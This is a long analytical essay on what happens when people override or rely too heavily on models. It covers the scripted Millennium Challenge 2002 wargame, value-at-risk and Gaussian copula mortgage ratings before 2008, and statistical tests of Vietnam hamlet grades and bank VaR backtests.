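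At a Pentagon briefing that September, Major General Dean Cash, whose office developed the concepts, said that two years earlier he had imagined submitting a problem to a "smart box" and walking round to the other side to collect courses of action (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He now thought the method was worth nothing without a commander's judgement, and he regretted that his organisation had promoted it as a "know-all, see-all tool".

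Joint Forces Command had tried out parts of Operational Net Assessment in a smaller game, Unified Vision 2001, in which Van Riper also played the enemy. In one engagement, Zenko writes, the controllers told Van Riper that US forces had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find the missiles, so the game could not test whether such sensors would work. The command nevertheless reported to Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper protested, he was promised that the next year's game would be free and honest.

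### The opening strike

Blue began with an ultimatum that made eight demands and expired on the morning of 27 July. Van Riper's character had twice tried and failed to open talks, American forces were gathering in the Gulf, and Washington had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war. He concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. The day before the deadline, about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use rehearsed the strike over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue.

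Red then fired missiles from launchers on shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis system, which tracks and intercepts incoming missiles. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Zenko reports that Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that it took five or perhaps ten minutes.

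Operational Net Assessment had not warned Blue's staff of the strike. Cash acknowledged that it had "obviously" failed. He said the organisers, who could see both sides, knew the strike was coming and wondered why the staff did not. According to Van Riper, an intelligence summary dated 15 July had already described Red's flights over water as consistent with training to hit a valuable US target with several kinds of missile at nearly the same time.

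Cash also said that Bell, unlike his staff, had sensed the danger through talking to other commanders. The fleet was lost anyway, but Cash's account suggests that the staff's tools, which he said the organisers had required them to use, were part of the problem.

### Four ships

The loss of the fleet threatened the rest of the schedule. Paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a forced landing with real aircraft and ships, but they could not do it in a scenario where Blue had lost its navy. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," Kernan told Zenko. He directed the control group to refloat the virtual ships.

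According to Van Riper's report, the controllers ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the same attack and found much heavier losses, including ships of both kinds. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise", and that rulings on land and air forces continued to depart from the simulation in the same way.

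*Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article by Gary Anderson, a member of the red team, and Dave Dilegge, describes how the controllers refloated the fleet more than once, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. The controllers promised Red that the analysis would note the earlier results, but Anderson and Dilegge say that it did not. Their claim seems too strong, because Zenko found that the command's 752-page final report described how Red had caught Blue off guard.

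The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compares Millennium Challenge 2002 with a game that Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Several Japanese carriers were sunk in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the senior officers who had planned the battle. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle.

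### Errors on both sides

An umpire can also have a good reason to overturn a result, because simulations contain errors. Several of the errors in Millennium Challenge favoured Red.

One problem was that a fault in how the programs worked together kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper himself reports this. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his assessment, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

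Kernan described two other errors that may have mattered more. The real ships in the exercise had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match. Ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon suddenly appeared just off Red's shore at about the time Red attacked. The organisers had also switched off part of the ships' self-defence because it kept firing at airliners and merchant ships in the simulation. Kernan thought this might explain some of the losses to cruise missiles.

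Because of these errors, the figure of 19 sunken ships is not a reliable forecast of what such an attack would do to a real fleet. The errors were a reason to correct the simulation and run the attack again, which Kernan himself said is easy to do in a simulation. They did not justify a figure of four, which according to Van Riper was chosen to suit the schedule. They also do not explain why Operational Net Assessment gave the staff no warning, since that failure came before anyone fired a missile.

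Other features of the game favoured Blue. Blue had weapons that nobody expected to be ready by 2007, including an airborne laser. According to Van Riper, it fired 117 ship-launched interceptors. The Navy expected its first 50 capable of stopping ballistic missiles in 2008, so even if those had arrived a year early, Blue would have fired 67 more than existed. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defence.

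The rules for fighting at night also changed repeatedly. By 29 July only Blue's ground troops could start a fight at night. When Red wanted terrorists to shoot down an airliner carrying American forces to the region, the controllers refused because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment was short of memory and could not stop or change its run.

### Playing to a script

On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, so Blue no longer faced an opponent who could choose his own moves. Van Riper told his team to follow the orders, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

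Messages reproduced in Van Riper's report show how this worked. In one, Red's missile defences were to switch on their radars and absorb the expected American strikes. If too many still worked afterwards, the controllers would turn them off. On 5 August Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them. When Blue could not find the rogue general in the simulation, the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

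Van Riper saw three possible explanations for the surrender on the islands. The organisers might have made Red too strong, Operational Net Assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation might have left Red with too many troops. Each explanation had different implications for the concepts, but once the controllers had scripted the outcome, nobody could tell which was right.

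The two sides also disagreed about whether Van Riper could use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, as he wanted to. The exercise director refused because it did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. Van Riper replied that the character, as the command's specialists had written him, clearly would use it. Cash maintained that it made no sense for the character they had created.

Some rulings also made Operational Net Assessment look better than it was. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that the database could make a large force unnecessary. According to Van Riper, the intelligence for the raid had come from a special operations cell in the control group, and staff later "reverse-engineered" the operation to tie it to the database. At the September briefing, Cash credited the method with persuading Bell to send a small team instead of a conventional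 force, possibly for the same raid.

In another case, Blue bombed a store of chemical warheads. Kernan and Cash said that such a strike would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, and Cash asked why Operational Net Assessment had not warned of this. Van Riper, apparently describing the same incident, records that the controllers ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and caused no casualties.

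The clearest wrong prediction concerned telephones. Red avoided them for anything important. It sent its most sensitive orders by courier, and its control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft for take-off. Van Riper's character also gave his officers general instructions and trusted them to act without further orders. The controllers' intelligence staff nevertheless predicted what Americans would do in Red's place. They assumed that when Blue destroyed certain parts of Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could intercept. They gave up this assumption only after detailed briefings. More data would not have helped, because the database already contained information about Red's methods.

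### The commanders' reply

Kernan answered that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organisers had about 17 days for the whole event and could use the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, a commander who found chemical weapons on his landing site would wait or land elsewhere. In 2002 the aircraft had to return to other duties and the troops had few other places to land, so the controllers ruled that Red could not use the weapons at that point.

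He also argued that winning was not always the point. In one raid, the organisers forced Blue to act early to see whether its commanders could absorb new intelligence and agree on a plan quickly. They also tested a system that let Bell stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country. Neither test depended on who won, so the exercise could produce good evidence about communications and staff work even when events were scripted.

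It could not do the same for effects-based operations, because that theory makes claims about how an enemy will react. Cash seemed to accept the principle, telling reporters that as an experimenter he wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail. According to the blog post *Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), Kernan had said before the exercise that if you already know what the final report will look like, you probably do not have an experiment.

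Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that it had ensured a Blue victory by constraining Red until "the end state was scripted". The summary of the report published by the Hoover Institution still describes the event as "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

### What Blue's victory could prove

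A result is evidence for a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been wrong. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Operational Net Assessment works. If the controllers make sure that Blue wins whether or not the method works, Blue's win should not change the observer's estimate.

The opening strike was more informative than Blue's later victory, because Red could still choose its own moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good database would miss such an attack one time in five and a useless one four times in five. An observer who thought the database had a 50 percent chance of working should lower that to 20 percent after a miss. The command instead refloated the ships and treated Blue's victory as a finding, which replaced an informative result with an uninformative one.

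Zenko writes that after Van Riper's complaints leaked, senior officials insisted the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Kernan was more careful, telling reporters on 17 September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for Operational Net Assessment were "not there yet".

His own command, U.S. Joint Forces Command, did not wait for them. By its own account, it sent the Pentagon's Joint Staff a proposal for Operational Net Assessment that same month, and the council that approves military requirements endorsed the final version in December 2003. The command's account of the method cites the final report on Millennium Challenge, which found that the method had "contributed to Blue Force success" by giving Blue a better understanding of the enemy. It also cites survey answers from participants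 who found the method useful, and later exercises, so the case for the method did not rest on the scripted victory alone. But the account does not mention that the controllers had guaranteed Blue's success.

Overruling a model is a common mistake. At JPMorgan a risk manager dismissed a projection, and before 2008 some credit ratings analysts overrode their models. In Millennium Challenge, the organisers discarded the simulation's results and still presented the exercise as a test that their concepts had passed, which makes the error harder for outsiders to detect. An official who read only that the method had contributed to success in a $250 million experiment would have had no reason to ask what had happened to the fleet.

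Some participants did learn from the defeat. Bell called it a "eureka" moment and estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. Zenko concludes that the exercise was still useful, because of what participants learned and because the affair raised doubts about the Pentagon's plans for high-technology warfare.

### The end of effects-based operations

Joint Forces Command abandoned the theory six years later. Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) reprints a memorandum of 14 August 2008 from General James Mattis, who then headed the command. In the accompanying *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis called the principles behind effects-based operations and Operational Net Assessment "fundamentally flawed" and ordered his staff to stop using or promoting them.

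Mattis objected mainly that the concepts promised more accurate prediction than anyone could achieve against an enemy with a will of his own. His chief example was Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, in which, according to several studies, the Israeli army performed badly partly because it relied on effects-based ideas. He did not mention Millennium Challenge, but he wrote that the US military had "fast-tracked" some concepts and let them gain influence before experiments or combat had proved them.

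He argued that the approach was useful only for attacking "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, because analysts can measure what happens when a bomb hits one. Systems analysis handled similar problems well in the 1960s.

Two Air Force colonels, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, thought Mattis had gone too far. In a reply excerpted by Small Wars Journal, they argued that effects-based planning was valuable but that Joint Forces Command had spoiled it by promising "unattainable predictability" and tying it to rigid computer models, including Operational Net Assessment. They agreed with Mattis that the command had promised too much from the models but, unlike him, wanted it to separate out the useful parts of the planning method and improve them.

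## Bank risk models and mortgage ratings before 2008

A bank records a profit or loss every trading day, so it can test its risk models far more often than a general can test a war plan. By the early 2000s, large banks relied on such models to limit what their traders could risk. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, used related models to grade securities made from home loans. Then US house prices fell, and banks and insurers lost tens of billions of dollars on securities that had carried the top grade. Some critics blamed a single formula, while others blamed the people who used or overrode it.

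### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a bank's estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day 99 percent VaR of $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

A common way to calculate VaR is to apply the price changes from each of the past 500 trading days to today's portfolio and rank the 500 results. The worst 1 percent is five days, so VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. A quicker method assumes that gains and losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. It multiplies the standard deviation, which measures how widely daily results spread around their average, by 2.33.

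A 99 percent VaR marks where the worst 1 percent of outcomes begins, but it does not measure how large the losses beyond that threshold are. Suppose a bank earns $2 million for insuring a bond for a year, with a 0.5 percent chance of having to pay out $300 million. The bank makes money 99.5 percent of the time, so its VaR for the year shows no loss. If it insures a second, unrelated bond on the same terms, the chance of at least one payout is just under 1 percent, and the VaR still shows no loss. With a third, the chance rises to 1.5 percent and the VaR jumps to $294 million. Each bond added the same amount of risk, but a manager watching only the VaR would have seen no potential loss until the third. Banks can also report expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the threshold, but they have very few observations to estimate it from.

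The figure also depends on which days the data cover. Suppose a portfolio's daily results had a standard deviation of $1 million during two quiet years, which gives a VaR of about $2.3 million. If markets then become three times as volatile, the bank will lose more than $2.3 million on about 22 percent of days instead of 1 percent. The VaR will rise only as the turbulent days enter the data.

A low VaR can encourage the bank to take more risk. A trader whose limit is a VaR of $10 million can double his holdings when measured volatility halves, so he may have his largest position just as volatility starts to rise. A backtest, which counts how often losses exceeded the VaR, will not reveal the problem if it covers the same quiet years.

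### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007 Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value that year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses should occur if they follow the normal curve.

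| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency under the normal curve |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | One trading day in 44 |
| 3 | One trading day in 741, or about every 3 years |
| 4 | Every 126 years |
| 5 | Every 13,932 years |
| 7 | Every 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | Every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, reported several 25-standard-deviation losses. Dowd and colleagues compare the chance of just one such loss, under a normal distribution, to that of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

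When an event occurs that should be practically impossible under a model, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong. Nassim Taleb, a former trader, makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), using the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners excused the loss as a "10 sigma" event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the mean. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where a strange result may be better evidence about the ruler than about the table.

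Bayes' rule shows how strongly a single extreme loss counts against the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts out favouring the normal curve by a million to one over a curve on which a ten-standard-deviation loss occurs once in 5,000 days. On the normal curve, such a loss occurs about once in 10²³ days, so after seeing one, the observer should favour the alternative by more than a trillion to one.

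A defender of the bank could say that real markets have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are more common than the normal curve implies. Dowd and colleagues reply that even if the true probability were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher, it would still be negligible, but some fat-tailed curves raise it by far more. On one that statisticians often use, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but plausible. Anyone who makes this defence, however, admits that the normal curve was the wrong one. Several such days in a row also suggest that the bank's estimate of the standard deviation was too low, as it would be if the data came from a calm period.

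Adding a safety margin would not have fixed the normal curve either. The forum post *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model* warns against simply doubling or tripling the stated uncertainty of an unreliable model. Its example is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, apparently a move of 20 standard deviations. Even with the standard deviation tripled, such a fall would still be expected only once in about 300 million years under a normal curve.

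### Turning risky mortgages into triple-A securities

The largest losses of the crisis came from securities built from home loans. A mortgage-backed security entitles investors to the payments on a pool of mortgages. Its creators usually divide it into tranches that take losses in a fixed order. Meissner, in *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula*, describes this order as a waterfall, in which once losses use up one tranche, any further losses flow into the next.

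Suppose the bottom tranche absorbs the first 5 percent of losses on the pool, a middle tranche absorbs the next 3 percent, and the senior tranches absorb the rest. The agencies might rate the senior tranches AAA, the highest grade, and the middle one BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds had rules against buying anything below investment grade.

BBB tranches were hard to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, bankers pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage securities into a new security, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches as well. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference that nobody had wanted the BBB tranches, "so we created the investor". The agencies rated most of the new security triple-A.

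The bankers argued, and the agencies agreed, that pooling made the CDO safer because two BBB tranches were unlikely to fail at the same time. This was doubtful because a national fall in house prices can ruin a hundred BBB tranches at once, even if each is backed by mortgages in a different city. If losses rise from 4 percent to 8 percent in every mortgage pool, every tranche like the one in the example goes from intact to worthless.

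### The Gaussian copula

To rate a CDO, an analyst needs to know how likely its assets are to default together. The agencies and banks mostly estimated this with a family of models called Gaussian copulas. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace the family to Oldrich Vasicek, who developed the first such model in finance, and David X. Li, who later introduced copula functions from actuarial science.

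The simplest version has one factor, the state of the economy, and gives the share of loans in a very large pool that default in that state:

conditional default rate = N( (N⁻¹(*p*) − √*r* × *M*) / √(1 − *r*) )

Here *p* is the probability that any one loan defaults over the period, averaged over good and bad states of the economy. *M* is the state of the economy, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, where zero is an average state and negative numbers are bad ones. The correlation *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the borrowers' fortunes depend on the shared economy. N(*x*) is the probability that a random number from the same distribution falls below *x*. N⁻¹ reverses this. For example, N⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 because 5 percent of such numbers fall below −1.645.

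The formula comes from a model that gives each borrower a score, √*r* × *M* + √(1 − *r*) × *e*, where *e* is a separate random number for the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if the score is below N⁻¹(*p*). Once *M* is fixed, only *e* is uncertain, and the formula gives the probability that *e* is low enough to cause a default.

Suppose *p* is 5 percent and the economy is in a state so bad that it occurs once in 1,000 periods, so *M* is −3.09. If *r* is 0.1, the expression inside the outer N is (−1.645 + 0.977) / 0.949, or −0.70, and the default rate is about 24 percent. If *r* is 0.3, it is (−1.645 + 1.692) / 0.837, or 0.06, and the default rate is about 52 percent.

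If lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, a senior tranche that absorbs losses only above 30 percent of the pool is untouched at a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.3, it absorbs 22 of the 70 percentage points it covers, so its investors lose almost a third of their money.

| Correlation *r* | Default rate in an average state (*M* = 0) | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 state | Loss to the senior tranche in the bad state |
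| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 24% | None |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 52% | About a third |
| 0.8 | 0.01% | 99% | Nearly everything |

In an ordinary year, mortgage pools with higher default correlation have fewer defaults. A run of such years can therefore make a dangerous pool look safer than a safe one. To estimate the correlation, an analyst needs data from bad years as well as good ones.

The senior tranche also takes losses if *r* stays at 0.1 but the default probability *p* is 10 percent instead of 5, because the default rate in the bad state is then 37 percent. Both examples use the same formula and change only one input.

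### How the agencies used the model

The agencies had little evidence for either number. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that the records of defaults on subprime mortgage securities, which were backed by loans to riskier borrowers, began only in the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. Like the banks' one-day risk models, the rating models relied on data from a calm period, but they forecast years ahead.

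The agencies relied mostly on judgement to estimate the correlation. When Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO Evaluator rating program in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, the figure it also used for companies in the same industry. That is the higher figure in the worked example, but it was still too low for BBB tranches, which tend to fail in the same circumstances. If their true correlation was closer to 0.8, a bad enough economy would wipe out almost all of them.

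The agencies also split the work between two groups. One rated the mortgage securities, and the other then used methods designed for corporate debt to rate the CDOs made from them. If the first group was too optimistic about house prices, its error carried over into the CDO ratings.

Bankers could download the rating agencies' software and check the likely rating of a CDO before submitting it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still earn large triple-A tranches. High yields usually signal high risk, so these programs tended to pick assets whose risk the agencies' models had underestimated. The rating became less informative once people were rewarded for getting a good one.

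The demand for CDOs also weakened an older check on mortgage lending. The traditional buyers of BBB tranches had examined the underlying mortgages carefully. CDO managers drove them out by paying high prices, and many of these new buyers did not examine the mortgages carefully. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own. The agencies' ratings therefore helped lower the quality of the loans they were supposed to measure.

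### The losses

Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) attributes 42 percent of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by mortgage and similar securities. By October 2008 these CDOs had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

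The Swiss banking regulator's report on UBS (EBK 2008) describes how the trouble spread from subprime loans to the rest of the US housing market, and then to securities backed by car loans, student loans and aircraft leases. Diversifying across these assets protected investors less than they had expected.

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, shows how a bad rating could distort a bank's VaR. By April 2008 it had written down $37.4 billion in nine months, the most any bank had reported, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). According to a report UBS published for shareholders that month, its risk controllers had chosen the price history for each security according to its rating. Until the third quarter of 2007, the five-year price history for triple-A securities showed little movement, so even large unhedged holdings of the safest-looking tranches added little to the bank's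 VaR.

UBS's shareholder report on its write-downs called the investment bank's reliance on VaR "inappropriate", according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. It also found that in 2007, while UBS analysts were warning about subprime mortgages, the teams trading mortgage securities and CDOs were asking for higher risk limits. Senior managers in the investment bank had failed to demand risk assessments from those teams. The bank's lawyers and internal auditors prepared the underlying investigation with outside firms, as Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes. UBS was therefore partly investigating itself, but the report still faulted management as well as the reliance on VaR.

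### Was the formula to blame?

The best-known attack on the copula is *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article by the journalist Felix Salmon (2009). Salmon wrote that Li's formula would go down in history as instrumental in the losses. He also wrote that people ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money, which suggests that the formula alone was not to blame.

Some of those warnings were public. In October 2001 *Risk*, a trade magazine widely read by bank modellers, published "Copulas and credit models", a technical article by Rüdiger Frey, Alexander McNeil and a co-author. It showed that models with the same default probabilities and correlations can give very different chances of many borrowers defaulting together, depending on the type of copula. The Gaussian copula gives low chances of such extreme events. When the magazine reprinted the article years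 later in *Risk 25*, it said readers had been warned of the model's "blind spot". The uncertainty about which copula to use was structural, so analysts could not have removed it by estimating *r* more precisely.

Practitioners knew about the problems too. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build financial models. Anyone interviewed after the crash had a reason to claim to have seen it coming, so the most useful interviews are the eight with quants from before the summer of 2007. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a junior quant, defended it as flexible and quick to compute but admitted that it understated extreme events. Five people are a small sample, and one of the critics was promoting a rival model, but it is hard to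 argue that the whole profession believed in the formula.

Quants complained mainly that the model did not fit market prices. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool, so one correlation should have explained all their prices. In practice, traders had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. On some days in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to "junk" status, no correlation could reproduce the market's prices. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but the industry kept using the model.

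Bonuses had a lot to do with why banks used the same copula model to value CDOs. A CDO trade might last ten years, and traders wanted to record all the expected profit on the first day so that it would count towards that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if they accepted the valuation, and they most readily accepted valuations from the model everyone else used. A monthly survey compared each bank's valuations with those of its competitors, so a quant with a better model would have appeared to be wrong. J.P. Morgan developed the version of the copula that became the market standard, but did not use it for its own valuations until a year later, when other banks had already adopted it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil praised this part of the research in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), writing that far too few people notice the political pressures on quants inside banks.

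MacKenzie and Spears also compare losses between bank departments. The derivatives departments used Gaussian copulas for CDOs made of corporate debt, and some lost around $1 billion. A loss that could destroy a global bank would be more like $20 billion to $50 billion. Losses that large came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments usually handled and few people had modelled in detail. The comparison suggests that using the formula was not enough to ruin a bank. But corporate debt never suffered a shock like the fall in US house prices, so the comparison doesn't show that the formula was sound.

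Agencies also overrode their models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated triple-A with the share that its model would have rated triple-A. Of the agency's adjustments, 84 percent increased the triple-A share, and on average the agency added 12.1 percentage points. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Differences in CDO managers' experience or in extra protection, such as insurance, did not explain the adjustments.

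The agency increased the triple-A share most for the CDOs that the model rated worst. In the bottom fifth, the model would have given triple-A to 42.6 percent of the CDO, but the agency gave it to 69.4 percent. Triple-A investors were therefore protected against losses of up to 30.6 percent instead of 57.4 percent. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3, losses reach 52 percent in the bad state, so investors would have lost money on the agency's triple-A tranche but not on the model's.

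Only 1.4 percent of the triple-A CDO tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's own published limit on the probability of default for that grade. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the tranches it rated triple-A would have been rated BBB on average.

Competition may explain some of this. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Triple-A tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. A second rating would not have made investors safer if each agency was trying to match the other.

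Even so, following the model would not have been enough. Griffin and Tang show only that the model's results were more accurate than the final ratings. If the true correlation between BBB tranches was 0.8, the model's smaller triple-A tranche would also have lost almost everything in the bad state.

Emanuel Derman, a Columbia University professor and head of risk at an investment firm, put more of the responsibility on users. In a speech reported in Risk.net's *Quant Congress*, he said models had not caused the crisis but that people who use them must remember their shortcomings. This is good advice, but many of the quants had remembered the shortcomings and used the model anyway because their employers gave them little choice.

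The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission likewise blamed human action and inaction, not "computer models gone haywire". It also found that banks and agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgement. Only the commission's six Democrats supported these conclusions, according to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011). The four Republicans dissented, and one of their dissents called the majority's explanation too broad because it did not separate essential causes from minor ones.

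Bad incentives probably explain more than the formula does. They account for the optimistic adjustments, the search for assets that would beat the rating models, and the survival of a model its own developers disliked. A better formula would have been subject to the same pressures. But incentives cannot explain everything, because Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the safest-looking tranches. The commission concluded that these banks believed their own models. If their executives had known what the tranches were worth, they would have had a strong reason to sell them.

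The Gaussian copula remained in use after the crisis. Before 2007 its users normally assumed that creditors would recover 40 percent of what a bankrupt company owed, whatever the state of the economy. During the crisis the model often could not match the prices of the safest tranches, so users began assuming lower recoveries in bad times. Traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood the model, and replacing it would have taken more work than repairing it.

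## Statistical tests of the old models and of human judgement

Histories of these models seldom show what would have happened if a model's output had been different. Researchers have answered that question for the hamlet grades, and have tested VaR and mortgage default models against banks' and lenders' own records.

### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

American air planners in South Vietnam considered the security grades of hamlets when deciding where to bomb. Comparing bombed hamlets with the rest cannot show whether the bombing made them safer, because planners may have picked places where the insurgency was already growing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) used the way the grades were calculated to get around this problem.

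The computer turned advisers' answers about each hamlet into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each score to a whole number, and combined the rounded scores into the hamlet's grade, which was all the planners saw. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, so two hamlets with almost identical answers could get different grades.

Nobody saw the unrounded scores during the war, because the computer never saved them. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from tapes of the advisers' answers and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. The papers also show how arbitrary the lines between grades were. For at least one set of questions, the designers asked field officers for the probabilities, received widely differing answers, dropped the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

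In the quarter after a grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a line than in hamlets just above it. The average share was 28 percent. Before the grading, the two groups had been alike in bombing, Viet Cong attacks and nearly everything else in the records. The grade had no measurable effect on where ground troops went. The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the military ran the program as a trial without distributing the results. Falling below a line that year had no effect on later bombing, which suggests that the grade itself, rather than some hidden difference between the hamlets, led to the extra strikes in later years.

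From the grading until the US withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above it. The study's estimates imply that the hamlets just below were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in their village. The effect of bombing is the second difference divided by the first, so each extra percentage point of months with strikes raised the chance of a squad by a little over one point. Strikes hit the average hamlet in 26 percent of months, so average bombing raised that chance by about 27 points compared with no bombing.

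That is a large effect, since 38 percent of the sample had a squad, but given the margin of error it could be anywhere from about 5 points to nearly 50. Average bombing also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. Many of these outcomes come from the same advisers' reports that produced the grades, and an adviser might have described a bombed hamlet differently. This is less of a concern because opinion surveys and separate military records show similar patterns.

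Bombing a hamlet also made it less secure, which lowered its next score and made further strikes more likely. A planner who saw that bombed hamlets kept getting bad scores could have concluded that he was choosing the right targets.

The results apply only to places that the Americans bombed because of their grade. If planners knew that a hamlet sheltered an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study measures the effect of bombing when planners had little intelligence. It covers the South in the last years of the war, so it cannot settle LeMay's dispute with the SIGMA controllers about bombing the North.

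The scores had some value, since large changes in a hamlet's score corresponded to real changes in its security. But they did not show whether bombing would improve security. More accurate scores would have helped planners find insecure hamlets, which they would then have bombed with the same bad results.

### Counting the days a bank lost too much

A backtest of an accurate 99 percent VaR should find about 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the VaR, in 250 trading days. If breaches are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *k* breaches in *n* days is

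P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *p* is 0.01. Over 250 days, an accurate model has no breaches about 8 percent of the time and five or more about 11 percent of the time. It has ten or more only about 2.5 times in 10,000.

Ten breaches in a year are therefore strong evidence against a model, but three or four prove little. If a bank understates its risk so that breaches occur on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should, it will still have four or fewer breaches in 44 percent of years.

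Banks' errors in 2007 and 2008 were often large enough to detect. Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) collected the breaches that large banks disclosed to the US securities regulator. Some banks used a 95 percent VaR, which should be breached about 13 times a year.

| Bank, 2007–2008 | VaR level | Expected breaches | Reported breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
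| Credit Suisse | 99% | 5 | 34 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 5 | 16 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 5 | 11 |
| Bear Stearns (one year) | 95% | 13 | 27 |
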